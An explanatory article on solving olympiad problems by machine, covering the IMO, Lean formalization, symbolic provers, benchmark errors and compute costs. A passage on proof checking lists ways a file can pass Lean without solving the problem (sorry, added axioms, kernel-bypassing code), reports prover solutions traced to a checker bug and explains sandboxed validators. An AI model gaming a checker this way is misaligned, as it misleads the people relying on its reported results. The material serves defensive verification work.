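# Solving mathematical olympiad problems by machine: automated theorem provers, language models and the compute they need

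## What the contest asks and what counts as solving it at reasonable cost

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs without human help. One of its best-known tests is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The problems are short, need little background knowledge and are new every year. Several hundred of the world's best young mathematicians attempt them under exam conditions, so a machine's score can be compared with theirs. A computer can search for a proof using fixed rules alone or with guidance from a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. The language model can also write the proof itself. These methods differ greatly in what they can solve and how much computation they need.

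### The contest

The IMO began in 1959. Each country may send up to six students, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. The IMO's *Regulations* permit pens, rulers and compasses and ban books, calculators and computers. Students hand in written proofs. Two examiners, called coordinators, then agree with the leaders of the student's team on a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each problem, for a maximum total of 42. They follow a marking scheme that a jury of all the team leaders has approved in advance.

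About half of the contestants win a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so the score needed for gold depends on how hard the papers are. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 students from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the medal boundaries as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, lists 55 golds, about 8% of the field. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, so a gold medallist needed the equivalent of four complete solutions plus one point. One British student scored exactly 29, with full marks on four problems, nothing on Problem 3 and one point on Problem 6.

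The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory, and none of them requires calculus. Problem 6 of 2026, which Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, reprints with the other five, needs only the idea of a common factor. Start from any whole number greater than 1. Each new term of the sequence is the smallest number larger than the last one that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, this gives

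15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54, 60, …

and from 45 onwards each term is 30 more than the term eight places before it. The problem is to prove that every such sequence repeats in this way: there are always positive whole numbers *T* and *L* with *a*ₙ₊ₜ = *a*ₙ + *L* for every *n* (the small *t* standing for *T*). A child can compute examples, and a computer can produce millions of them, but there are infinitely many starting numbers and the proof has to cover them all. Of the six British contestants one solved it, and the other five collected four points between them.

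Such proofs are usually hard because they are hard to find, and many are easy to check. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* gives the example of Problem 5 of 1987, which asks for a proof that *n* points can lie in the plane so that the distance between any two is irrational while any three form a genuine triangle with rational area. The points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on up to (*n*, *n*²) meet these conditions. The distance between the *i*-th and the *j*-th is |*i* − *j*| · √(1 + (*i* + *j*)²), which is irrational because 1 plus a positive square is never a square. The area of any triangle is half of a nonzero whole number. Checking this takes a minute or two, but nothing in the question suggests a parabola, and a solver who never thinks of one may make no progress. Other geometry problems can be hard for a similar reason. Chen's proof of Problem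 2 of 2026 relies on the midpoints of two segments that are absent from the statement, and the solver has to think of drawing them.

### Informal and formal proof

The proofs above are informal, which means they are written in ordinary mathematical prose and a reader judges them. Here is a smaller informal proof that if *n* is even, then so is *m* × *n*. Since *n* is even, *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. Then *m* × *n* = *m* × *k* + *m* × *k*, which is a number added to itself, so *m* × *n* is even.

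A formal proof puts the same argument into a language with exact rules, so that a program can check it. Such a program is a proof assistant. The one that researchers use most for olympiad problems is Lean, together with Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean's language. The even-number claim is an opening example in the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, and in the current version of Lean it fits on two lines:

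```lean
example (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h; use m * k; rw [hk]; ring
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces natural numbers *m* and *n*, gives the name `h` to the assumption that *n* is even, and sets the goal of proving that *m* × *n* is even. The second line is the proof. It consists of four tactics, which are commands that transform or close the current goal. `obtain` unpacks the assumption into a number *k* and the fact that *n* = *k* + *k*. `use m * k` gives *m* × *k* as the number that, added to itself, equals *m* × *n*. `rw [hk]` replaces *n* with *k* + *k*, and `ring` proves the remaining equation by the laws of arithmetic. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available facts and what remains to be proved. With `use m + k` instead, the last step fails and Lean reports an error.

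Only `use m * k` contains anything like an idea, and the other three tactics are routine. An olympiad proof is similar on a larger scale, in that somebody must invent a few steps and automation can often fill in the many others.

Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Each tactic has to produce a fully spelled-out piece of proof, and a small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks the complete proof. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that the kernel's approval covers exactly the statement that somebody typed in. The kernel does not check whether that statement means the same as the original problem.

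Writing a formal proof takes extra work. In *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL*, Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević (2020) compare official solutions with formal versions in Isabelle, another proof assistant. One problem, which they chose as an easy case, defines a sequence by a sum and requires a proof that its terms are positive. The official solution uses induction, subtracts one sum from another and relies on the fact that a coefficient vanishes. For the formal proof, they had to specify the kind of induction, cite a library fact to renumber the terms of a sum, and prove a separate lemma to split off the first term.

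The two kinds of proof also earn points differently. A coordinator can give 3 out of 7 for an informal proof with a good idea and a gap, while a formal proof scores 7 if it passes the kernel and 0 otherwise. Myers (2025) argued in a forum of Lean users that the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark machine attempts written in prose. He added that the machine should choose which attempt to hand in, since having a human pick the best of a hundred would make it a different contest.

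### Three ways of working

A symbolic prover uses fixed rules and hand-written heuristics rather than a trained model. The classic design goes back to John Alan Robinson's resolution principle of 1965. The program assumes the claim is false, adds the axioms, and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Jiang and colleagues state that in first-order logic, the standard language for such provers, a fair search will eventually find the contradiction if the claim follows from the axioms. There is no limit on how long this may take, and if the claim does not follow, the search may run forever. Modern provers such as E and Vampire refine this scheme with better ways of ordering formulas and discarding redundant ones. Other symbolic programs specialize, for instance in geometry.

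Language-model-guided search keeps the formal setting but uses a trained model to suggest each step. The model receives the proof state and proposes tactics, the proof assistant runs them and rejects those that fail, and a search program decides which of the resulting states to pursue. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) applied to that year's IMO problems alongside a separate geometry system, works this way. Most of the model's suggestions can be wrong without making the result wrong, because the kernel must accept any proof; bad suggestions only make the search take longer.

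The remaining approach is to have a language model write the whole proof, usually in prose, much as a contestant would. The problem doesn't have to be translated into a formal language, but there is no kernel to guarantee that the proof is correct, so a person or another model has to check it for gaps. In 2025, Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores this way, without Lean.

Many current systems mix these approaches. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a language model writes Lean code and revises it using the checker's feedback. *Magenta* (2026) combines informal reasoning with a Lean proof, and for the 2026 IMO it added a final judge to catch arguments that appeared in the prose but not in the formal version. AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google system, pairs a language model that suggests extra points and lines with a symbolic engine that makes all the deductions.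 A mixed system's score alone does not show how much the language model and the rules each contributed to a solution.

### Reasonable compute

There is no official definition of a reasonable amount of computation for an olympiad problem. One possible yardstick is the contest's nine hours of exam time. Google's 2024 systems exceeded it, taking up to three days on some problems (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). But a time limit does little to restrict computation, because a company can run thousands of processors at once. After the 2025 contest, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the AI models had used (Himalaya Times, 2025).

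One ordinary workstation is a much stricter yardstick. This is a desktop computer with a good processor and perhaps a single graphics card (GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models), which a mathematics department or a keen amateur might own. The largest language models do not fit on such a machine, but anyone can rent them over the internet and pay by the amount of text they process. The third yardstick is therefore a price per problem that an individual could pay, which here means a few tens of dollars at most. Current models can cost well under that. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gives prices between $0.12 and about $17 for the best runs of eight models on the full 2026 IMO paper.

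A system can pass one of these tests and fail another badly. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of three NVIDIA language models that officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one above the gold boundary. On both days it chose its submissions within 100 minutes, well within the time limit. But finding the six proofs took 1,464 GPU-hours, which would have been 61 days on a single GPU of the same type, even if the models had fitted on it.

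Those GPU-hours are test-time compute, which a system uses while working on a given problem. Its builders use training compute once, beforehand, however many problems follow. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of their three models on 512 GPUs and another on 272 machines with four GPUs each, and both started from an existing general model that had itself taken compute to train. A symbolic prover needs no training compute, but people spend years developing its rules. The three yardsticks apply to test-time compute, since that is what someone with a finished system needs for a new problem. The distinction is slightly less clear for AlphaProof, whose training loop kept running during the 2024 contest. That part of its training counts as test-time compute.

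### The IMO Grand Challenge

In 2019 a group around Lean, led by Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI program that could win a gold medal with both the problems and the proofs in Lean. Under the proposed rules the program would have the same time as a contestant, 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no other limit on its computing resources. Lean's kernel had to be able to check each proof in ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge needs, and there was no partial credit. The program also had to be open-source, be released before the first day of the contest, and run without internet access.

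When Quanta Magazine covered the project in September 2020, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expected that an entry that year would "probably get a zero". Lean's library still lacked some of the concepts needed just to state the problems. Working in prose looked even harder. Jason Rute recalled in a discussion with Kevin Buzzard, a member of the challenge's committee, that Selsam had said he would resign if a machine ever managed to work from prose to prose, because he thought it so unlikely (Rute and Buzzard, 2023). By November 2024 Buzzard was describing the challenge as basically inactive, and he explained that Selsam had become convinced that informal proof was the way forward (Buzzard and Blanc, 2024). Eight months later language models reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in prose.

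As of December 2026, machines have solved all six problems from that year's IMO, both in ordinary language and in formal proofs that a kernel has checked, at a cost of tens of dollars or less. Search by rules alone comes close to this standard only in geometry and parts of algebra. Researchers have not settled which part of the successful systems is responsible for their success, or what that success proves.

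## Stating the problem formally and checking the finished proof

Before a prover can start on an olympiad problem, a person or a program has to translate the problem into Lean. The kernel then checks the finished proof against that translation. Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO shows what this translation involves.

### From the blackboard to Lean

In the problem as IMO (2026) published it, a blackboard holds 2026 integers greater than 1, some of which may be equal. In each move, Confucius chooses two numbers *m* and *n*, both greater than 1, from different places on the board. He replaces one with their greatest common divisor, gcd(*m*, *n*), and the other with their least common multiple divided by that divisor, lcm(*m*, *n*)/gcd(*m*, *n*). He continues for as long as he can. Contestants must prove that (a) whatever he chooses, exactly one number *M* on the board is greater than 1 after finitely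 many moves, and (b) *M* does not depend on his choices.

Suppose the board holds only 12 and 18. Their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the new numbers are 6 and 36/6 = 6. A move on 6 and 6 gives 6 and 1, and the game stops with *M* = 6. With a 5 on the board as well, Confucius has a choice, but he ends up with 30 either way:

12, 18, 5 → 6, 6, 5 → 6, 1, 5 → 1, 1, 30

12, 18, 5 → 12, 1, 90 → 6, 1, 30 → 6, 1, 5 → 1, 1, 30

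Chen's proof is short. For part (a), if *m* and *n* have no common factor, the move produces a new 1, and 1s stay on the board for good. Otherwise the move lowers the product of all the numbers. The board has room for only so many 1s and the product cannot keep falling, so the moves must end. For part (b), Chen counts how many times a prime such as 2 divides each number (twice for 12 and once for 18). A move turns two such counts *x* ≤ *y* into *x* and *y* − *x*, which have the same gcd as before. The gcd of all the counts therefore never changes, and it equals the number of times 2 divides *M*.

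A prover needs the problem in Lean, without this argument. One way to write it is:

```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev Board := Fin 2026 → ℕ

def Move (b c : Board) : Prop :=
  ∃ i j : Fin 2026, i ≠ j ∧ 1 < b i ∧ 1 < b j ∧
    c = Function.update (Function.update b i (Nat.gcd (b i) (b j)))
          j (Nat.lcm (b i) (b j) / Nat.gcd (b i) (b j))

theorem imo2026_p1 (start : Board) (h : ∀ i, 1 < start i) :
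    (¬ ∃ s : ℕ → Board, s 0 = start ∧ ∀ k, Move (s k) (s (k + 1))) ∧
    ∃ M : ℕ, ∀ b : Board, Relation.ReflTransGen Move start b →
      (¬ ∃ c, Move b c) →
      (∃! i, 1 < b i) ∧ ∀ i, 1 < b i → b i = M := by
  sorry
```

A `Board` assigns a natural number to each of 2026 places. `Move b c` means that one move can turn board `b` into board `c`. A move takes two numbers above 1, at different places `i` and `j`, and puts their gcd at `i` and the quotient at `j`, changing nothing else. The theorem starts from any board whose numbers are all above 1. Its second line expresses termination by ruling out an endless sequence of moves. The rest is the claim that if Confucius can reach a board `b` from the start (`Relation.ReflTransGen`) and has no move left there, then exactly one place (`∃!`) on `b` holds a number above 1, and that number is *M*. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing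 proof, which the prover has to supply.

Part (b) depends on the theorem introducing `M` before `b`, which means a single *M* must work for every way of playing. If `b` came first, each final board could have its own *M*, and the theorem would no longer state part (b). Without `i ≠ j`, Confucius could pair a number with itself and turn it into 1, so the board could end up all 1s and the theorem would be false. Leaving out the line about endless sequences would make the theorem easier than the original problem, though still true. Lean accepts all these versions as well-formed statements.

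Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 IMO, has published rules for translating IMO problems into Lean, titled *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. He asks that each formal statement include everything a contestant has to prove, with no simplification and no hints. He warns that the risk of mistakes is high when nobody has tested a statement by writing a formal solution to it.

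Problems about games are especially awkward to formalize. In Problem 4 of 2026, Mulan repeatedly cuts a paper triangle in two and Shan-Yu discards one of the pieces. Mulan wins if the remaining triangle ever has an angle of exactly θ. A Lean version has to define a strategy, and Myers points out that a strategy must depend only on what the player is entitled to know. Experts at Google DeepMind formalized past IMO problems for a public benchmark. For Problem 3 of 2012, a guessing game against a liar, Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, found only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for missing content, where the statement should have been.

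### Finding the answer before there is a theorem

Problem 4 asks for which values of θ Mulan can force a win. The answer is 180°/*n* for every whole number *n* ≥ 2, and there is no theorem to prove until someone finds it. Problems 3 and 5 of 2026 also ask for an unknown answer, as did all five of the 2025 problems outside geometry, according to *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025).

A faithful Lean version of such a problem has two blanks, one for the answer and one for the proof. Myers gives the example of finding the exponents *n* for which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The right answer is {1, 2}, and proving it means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a solver could also fill the first blank with "the set of all *n* for which the equation has a solution". The theorem to prove is then that a set equals itself, and Lean accepts a one-word proof. Myers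 knows of no general automatic test for whether an answer is genuine, so a person has to read it.

Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty by writing the correct answer into the statement. *The formal-imo benchmark*, the DeepMind collection with the missing guessing game, includes the answer and marks it with a special label. This can make the task much easier. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) asked language models to formalize 457 problems and checked whether the correct answer appeared in its proper place. On the first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 79% of the problems when told the answer and 27% when it had to find the answer itself. With ten attempts, the figures were 98% and 61%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so the gap has probably narrowed, but a score on statements that contain the answer still doesn't measure the ability to find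 it, which is part of the contest.

The usual method is to guess answers and then test them. For the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro propose hundreds of candidate answers with the help of small Python programs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof quickly disproved the vast majority of the wrong ones, which left the correct answers for full proof attempts. A wrong answer is often easy to disprove because one counterexample is enough.

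Trying to prove every candidate answer separately takes a lot of compute. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, trained two small provers to handle all the candidates at once. The prover receives a statement with an empty slot and a list of candidates. It writes one proof and lists the values for which that proof should work, and Lean tests those values in the slot. On 630 problems, all well below IMO level, this matched the accuracy of separate attempts with about 16,400 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem instead of 104,700. The prover may add its own answers only if they are whole numbers or decimals, to stop it from copying the question into the slot. That rule would exclude an answer such as "all functions *f*(*x*) = *x* + *c* with *c* > 0", the solution to Problem 5 of 2026.

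Even a proved answer can be incomplete if the formal statement is too weak. Sivakumar and colleagues give the example of *x*² − 4*x* = 0, where a solver might offer only *x* = 0 and miss *x* = 4. That answer can be proved if the statement requires only that the proposed values be solutions. Requiring the answer to equal the set of all solutions rules it out.

### How often translation fails

Sivakumar and colleagues cite a finding that experts can need more than eight hours to formalize a single IMO problem. Autoformalization, which translates problems by machine, is much faster, but its errors are hard to count because no program can fully check whether a formal statement means the same as the original prose.

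Lin and colleagues found a way to catch some of the errors. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. In one problem, children share 12 candies, each gets 4, and the task is to find the number of children. The Lean version required only a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 passed. The test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements with three open-weight translation models (models that anyone can download), and 1.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. The true error rates must be higher, because the test cannot detect a mistake that leaves only one provable answer or none.

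In geometry, the formal language may also lack the necessary definitions. Myers went through the 32 geometry problems set from 2006 to 2025 and judged that 18 needed a definition that Mathlib did not yet have, such as "angle bisector" or "convex quadrilateral". Specialized geometry programs have their own, narrower languages. The language of HAGeo, a geometry prover that uses no neural network, could express only about half of the problems its builders had collected, and fewer than 20% could be converted automatically.

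Standard test sets also contain mistakes. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 statements in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them harmless. For 398 of the warnings, Lean confirmed a real fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the statement or showing that its assumptions contradict each other. More than half of the confirmed faults were in one benchmark, ProverBench. In miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 school and olympiad problems, the number of confirmed faults ranged from 0 to 13 depending on the version, and papers often omit which version they used.

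A common cause of wrong formal statements is that Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and 2/0 is also 0. Myers recalls an AI attempt at Problem 6 of the 2001 IMO in which the miniF2F statement was wrong because it used this kind of subtraction. Lean also counts 0 as a natural number, which can make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

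Faults in formal statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written, and two provers solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell when the team tested provers on a repaired version of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems in which some statements had been too weak. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, its overall score gives little idea of the size of the error.

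A strong prover can expose mistakes in a formal statement by disproving one that is accidentally false or by finding a suspiciously easy proof. This has happened with open problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of which are stated in Lean in Formal Conjectures, a public collection run by Google DeepMind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, settled Problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. AI systems also revealed a missing assumption in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480, where the Lean text had *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

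### What the kernel's approval covers

The kernel's guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms a proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms, which mathematicians working in it routinely accept. A file can pass Lean's check in several ways without solving the original problem.

| What the file contains | Why Lean can accept it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in place of a proof | Lean gives only a warning | A list of the axioms used |
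| A new axiom that asserts the goal | Users may add axioms | The same list |
| The tactic `native_decide` | It relies on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel | The same list |
| An altered theorem or definition | The kernel checks whatever statement it receives | Comparison with a trusted copy |
| Code that inserts unchecked theorems | Lean's programming features can bypass the kernel | A second check by a fresh kernel |
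| An answer that restates the question | The proof is formally valid | A human reader |
| A wrong translation | The proof is formally valid | A human reader, or sometimes a proof that is too easy |

Some of these have occurred in published results. A bug in older versions of Lean let a tactic called `apply?` report success without a proper proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three claimed solutions by the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam contest for undergraduates. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a loophole that works will tend to spread even if the prover has no notion of cheating. Sometimes the Lean code proves something else. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code did not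 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

A validator is a program that guards against the first five problems in the table. SafeVerify, a validator anyone can use, takes two files, a trusted copy of the statement and the submitted proof. *OEIS Open* (2026) says that the benchmark's organizers first compile the submission with a clean copy of Lean. SafeVerify then checks that the theorem exactly matches the one in the trusted file and that the proof adds no extra axioms, and it rechecks every submitted declaration in a fresh kernel. According to *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), Axiom Math, a company that builds provers, reported using SafeVerify for its solutions to the 2025 Putnam contest.

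Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, does much the same job as SafeVerify. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of Erdős problems, runs it in a container separate from the AI's, and neither container has internet access. The containers are separate because an AI with full control of its own machine could change its copy of Mathlib, Lean or the problem. The two validators rarely disagree. *OEIS Open* reports that Comparator confirmed all the solutions that SafeVerify had accepted, except those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

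Strict checking takes time, so some developers use a less strict check. Axiom's own checker allows only the three standard axioms but does not run everything through the kernel again. *AXLE* (2026) explains that this makes the checker faster but means it would miss a theorem inserted by code that bypasses the kernel, which the company considers rare in ordinary AI proofs. The faster check may be reasonable for the millions of checks a prover needs during training. For a public claim, the stricter check is worth the extra time because it has to run only once per proof.

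Even the strictest validator relies on the kernel, and the kernel can have bugs. Xena links to a postmortem, published in August 2026 on the site of Lean's creator, about a bug that allowed the kernel to accept a false proof. For olympiad problems, this is a much smaller worry than a wrong statement. Olympiad proofs are short enough for a mathematician to look for the main idea, and an invalid proof that exploits a kernel bug would look very odd.

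### Who did the translating

Hubert and colleagues state that, at the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand after the contest released them. The experts left the answers blank for the machine to find. AlphaProof's running time of two to three days per solved problem does not include the experts' work, which could have taken several hours per problem if the eight-hour figure is typical.

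Translating a problem by hand can make the idea of the proof easier to find, even though the translation does not contain that idea. In the discussion of the 2025 problems, one participant wondered whether Problem 1, which concerns lines and points in the plane, would be easier for a prover if the Lean version used natural numbers instead of real coordinates. The same grid of points can be written either way, but a contestant would have to notice the simpler form without help.

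In 2025 there was no common formal version of the problems. Myers put his own Lean statements online during the contest and argued that companies would deserve criticism if they failed to agree on a shared version, because their results would be hard to compare. Harmonic and ByteDance each prepared their own statements for their formal provers, and Myers asked both why they had not left this to the IMO. Google and OpenAI worked in prose that year, so they did not need formal statements.

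By 2026 provers could do the translation themselves. AxiomProver, Axiom's system, takes a problem in ordinary language, writes it in Lean and then looks for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Systems that entered the 2026 IMO with prose proofs again needed no translation. Automatic translation removes the hidden human labour but makes checking the statement more important. If each statement had a 1.8% chance of being wrong, the lowest rate that Lin and colleagues measured, about one six-problem paper in ten would contain an error, and IMO problems are harder to translate than the ones in that test. An olympiad statement is usually short, and somebody who knows Lean can compare it with the original in minutes. Statements in research mathematics can be much harder to check. Xena describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture,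 a famous open problem, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

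## Search by rules alone: general provers and decision procedures for algebra

Once a problem is in a formal language, a symbolic prover can search for a proof. General provers such as Vampire and E accept statements from any branch of mathematics. A decision procedure handles only one class of statements, but it can determine whether any statement in that class is true if it has enough time. On olympiad problems, general provers tend to spend most of their time deriving irrelevant consequences, and the decision procedures for algebra slow down sharply with every extra variable.

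### Proof by contradiction, one clause at a time

Vampire proved more problems than any other system in every division of a recent world championship for theorem provers. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Vampire looks for a contradiction between the negated claim and the assumptions. It turns them all into clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must hold. It then combines clauses to derive new ones until it reaches a contradiction, which is a clause with no alternatives left.

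Suppose the task is to show that if 6 divides *n*, then so does 3. With D(*x*, *y*) for "*x* divides *y*", a refutation looks like this:

| | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not D(*x*, *y*), or not D(*y*, *z*), or D(*x*, *z*) | General fact about divisibility |
| 2 | D(3, 6) | Known fact |
| 3 | D(6, *n*) | Assumption |
| 4 | not D(3, *n*) | Negated claim |
| 5 | not D(3, *y*), or not D(*y*, *n*) | 1 and 4, with *x* = 3 and *z* = *n* |
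| 6 | not D(6, *n*) | 2 and 5, with *y* = 6 |
| 7 | (empty) | 3 and 6 |

Clause 1 includes D(*x*, *z*) as an alternative, and clause 4 rules out D(3, *n*). The two match if *x* is 3 and *z* is *n*, so the prover cancels them and keeps the rest of clause 1 as clause 5, which means that no multiple of 3 divides *n*. But 6 is a multiple of 3 and divides *n*, and this contradiction proves the claim.

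The table is short because it leaves out the useless steps. Clause 1 also combines with a copy of itself to give a rule for chains of four numbers, then five, and so on without end. Vampire therefore keeps new clauses on a waiting list, takes them one at a time and combines each with the clauses it has already processed. It simplifies the results and throws away redundant ones. The order in which it takes clauses can determine whether it finds a proof, so its developers advise users to run a schedule of different strategies.

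This kind of search can find steps that look inventive. Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026), in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, give an example about groups, which are systems with a multiplication and inverses where *ab* and *ba* may differ. Suppose that every square commutes with everything, so that *x*²*y* = *yx*² for all *x* and *y*. The claim is that *aba*⁻¹*b*⁻¹ also commutes with everything. The trick in the handwritten proof is to notice that

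*aba*⁻¹*b*⁻¹ = *a*² · (*a*⁻¹*b*)² · (*b*⁻¹)²,

which is a product of three squares. Vampire proves the claim without that hint. It helps that everything in the proof is a short combination of *a*, *b* and their inverses, so a systematic search can get there.

### Arithmetic solvers and hammers

In pure logic, plus and times are symbols defined by axioms, so a simple calculation can take many steps. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers have arithmetic built in. One part tracks the logical cases, and another checks whether the arithmetic in each case is consistent. Suppose *x* + *y* = 10 and at least one of them is above 6. To prove that *x* and *y* differ, the solver assumes *x* = *y* and tries the case *x* > 6. The arithmetic part finds a contradiction, because *x* has to be 5. The case *y* > 6 fails in the same way, and no other case remains, so *x* and *y* must differ.

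Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, are fast when a problem contains only specific quantities. A statement that begins "for all *x* and *y*" is much harder for them, because they have to choose which values to substitute for *x* and *y*.

A hammer makes these external programs available inside a proof assistant. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. Premise selection picks a few facts from the library that may help with the current goal. A translator then passes the goal and those facts to a prover such as Vampire. If the prover succeeds, the last part rebuilds the proof inside the assistant so the kernel can check it. The oldest and most successful hammer is Isabelle's Sledgehammer.

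Premise selection matters because a library such as Mathlib contains hundreds of thousands of facts, and a prover given all of them would generate too many consequences to search. LeanHammer, built by Zhu and colleagues, selects premises with a small neural network that converts the goal and every available fact into lists of numbers, then picks the facts whose lists are most similar to the goal's. LeanHammer proved 21% more goals this way than with earlier selection methods, and it takes well under ten seconds per goal on average. Because a trained model chooses the facts, LeanHammer is not purely symbolic, but every step after that choice follows fixed rules.

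### Why the search explodes

If a proof is 20 steps long and there are 30 possible steps at each point, there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible paths. A computer that tried a million paths a second would need about 10¹⁶ years to try them all, and a million such computers would still need ten billion years. If only three steps were plausible at each point, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁹, paths, and one computer could try them all in an hour. Real provers do better than these figures suggest because they discard redundant results and can reuse facts they have already derived. Still, for searches of this size, better judgement about which steps to try helps far more than faster hardware alone.

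The number can be much higher than the estimate of thirty. In *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 162 ways to apply one elementary fact, that *u*² + *v*² is at least 2*uv*, to an olympiad inequality in three variables. Only six of them left a statement that was still true.

Sometimes a handful of good choices is all that a solver lacks. Brown, Chvalovský and colleagues (2025), in *SMT and Functional Equation Solving over the Reals*, studied problems that ask for every function with a given property. One of them asks for all functions *f* on the real numbers such that, for all *x* and *y*,

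*f*(*x*² + *y*) + *f*(*f*(*x*) − *y*) = 2*f*(*f*(*x*)) + 2*y*².

The answer is *f*(*x*) = *x*². To prove that there is no other, assume that *f*(*c*) ≠ *c*² for some number *c*. The equation holds for every *x* and *y*, so the solver may insert any values it likes. Six pairs are enough:

- (0, 0) and (0, *f*(0)) together give *f*(0) = 0.
- (*c*, *f*(*c*)) and (*c*, −*c*²) have the same left side. Comparing the right sides gives *f*(*c*)² = *c*⁴, so *f*(*c*) must be −*c*². The left side is then *f*(0) = 0, which makes *f*(*f*(*c*)) equal to −*c*⁴.
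- (*c*, 0) gives *f*(*c*²) = *f*(*f*(*c*)) = −*c*⁴.
- (0, −*c*²) gives *f*(−*c*²) + *f*(*c*²) = 2*c*⁴. Both terms on the left are −*c*⁴, so *c* = 0. But *f*(0) = 0 = 0², which contradicts the choice of *c*.

Neither cvc5 nor Vampire could prove this in ten minutes. When the team added the six pairs by hand, both finished within a second, so the algebra was not the obstacle. The team then replaced the human hint with a mechanical method that sets one variable to something very simple, such as 0 or *c*, and leaves the other free. With four such equations in place of the original, Vampire needed less than three seconds.

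### Witnesses, induction hypotheses and invariants

Many olympiad proofs depend on something much less closely related to the problem statement than 0 or *c*. It may be a witness, an object that shows something exists, such as the parabola in the 1987 problem about irrational distances. A prover could try infinitely many expressions as a witness, so the calculation with 30 choices underestimates the difficulty of the search.

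Proofs by induction need a hypothesis that carries over from each number to the next, and the claim itself may not do. Take the claim that

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² < 2

for every *n*. Knowing that the sum is below 2 at one stage says nothing about whether it stays below 2 when the next term arrives. The stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/*n* does carry over, because the next term, 1/(*n* + 1)², is smaller than 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1). The solver has to think of the extra −1/*n*, which appears nowhere in the problem.

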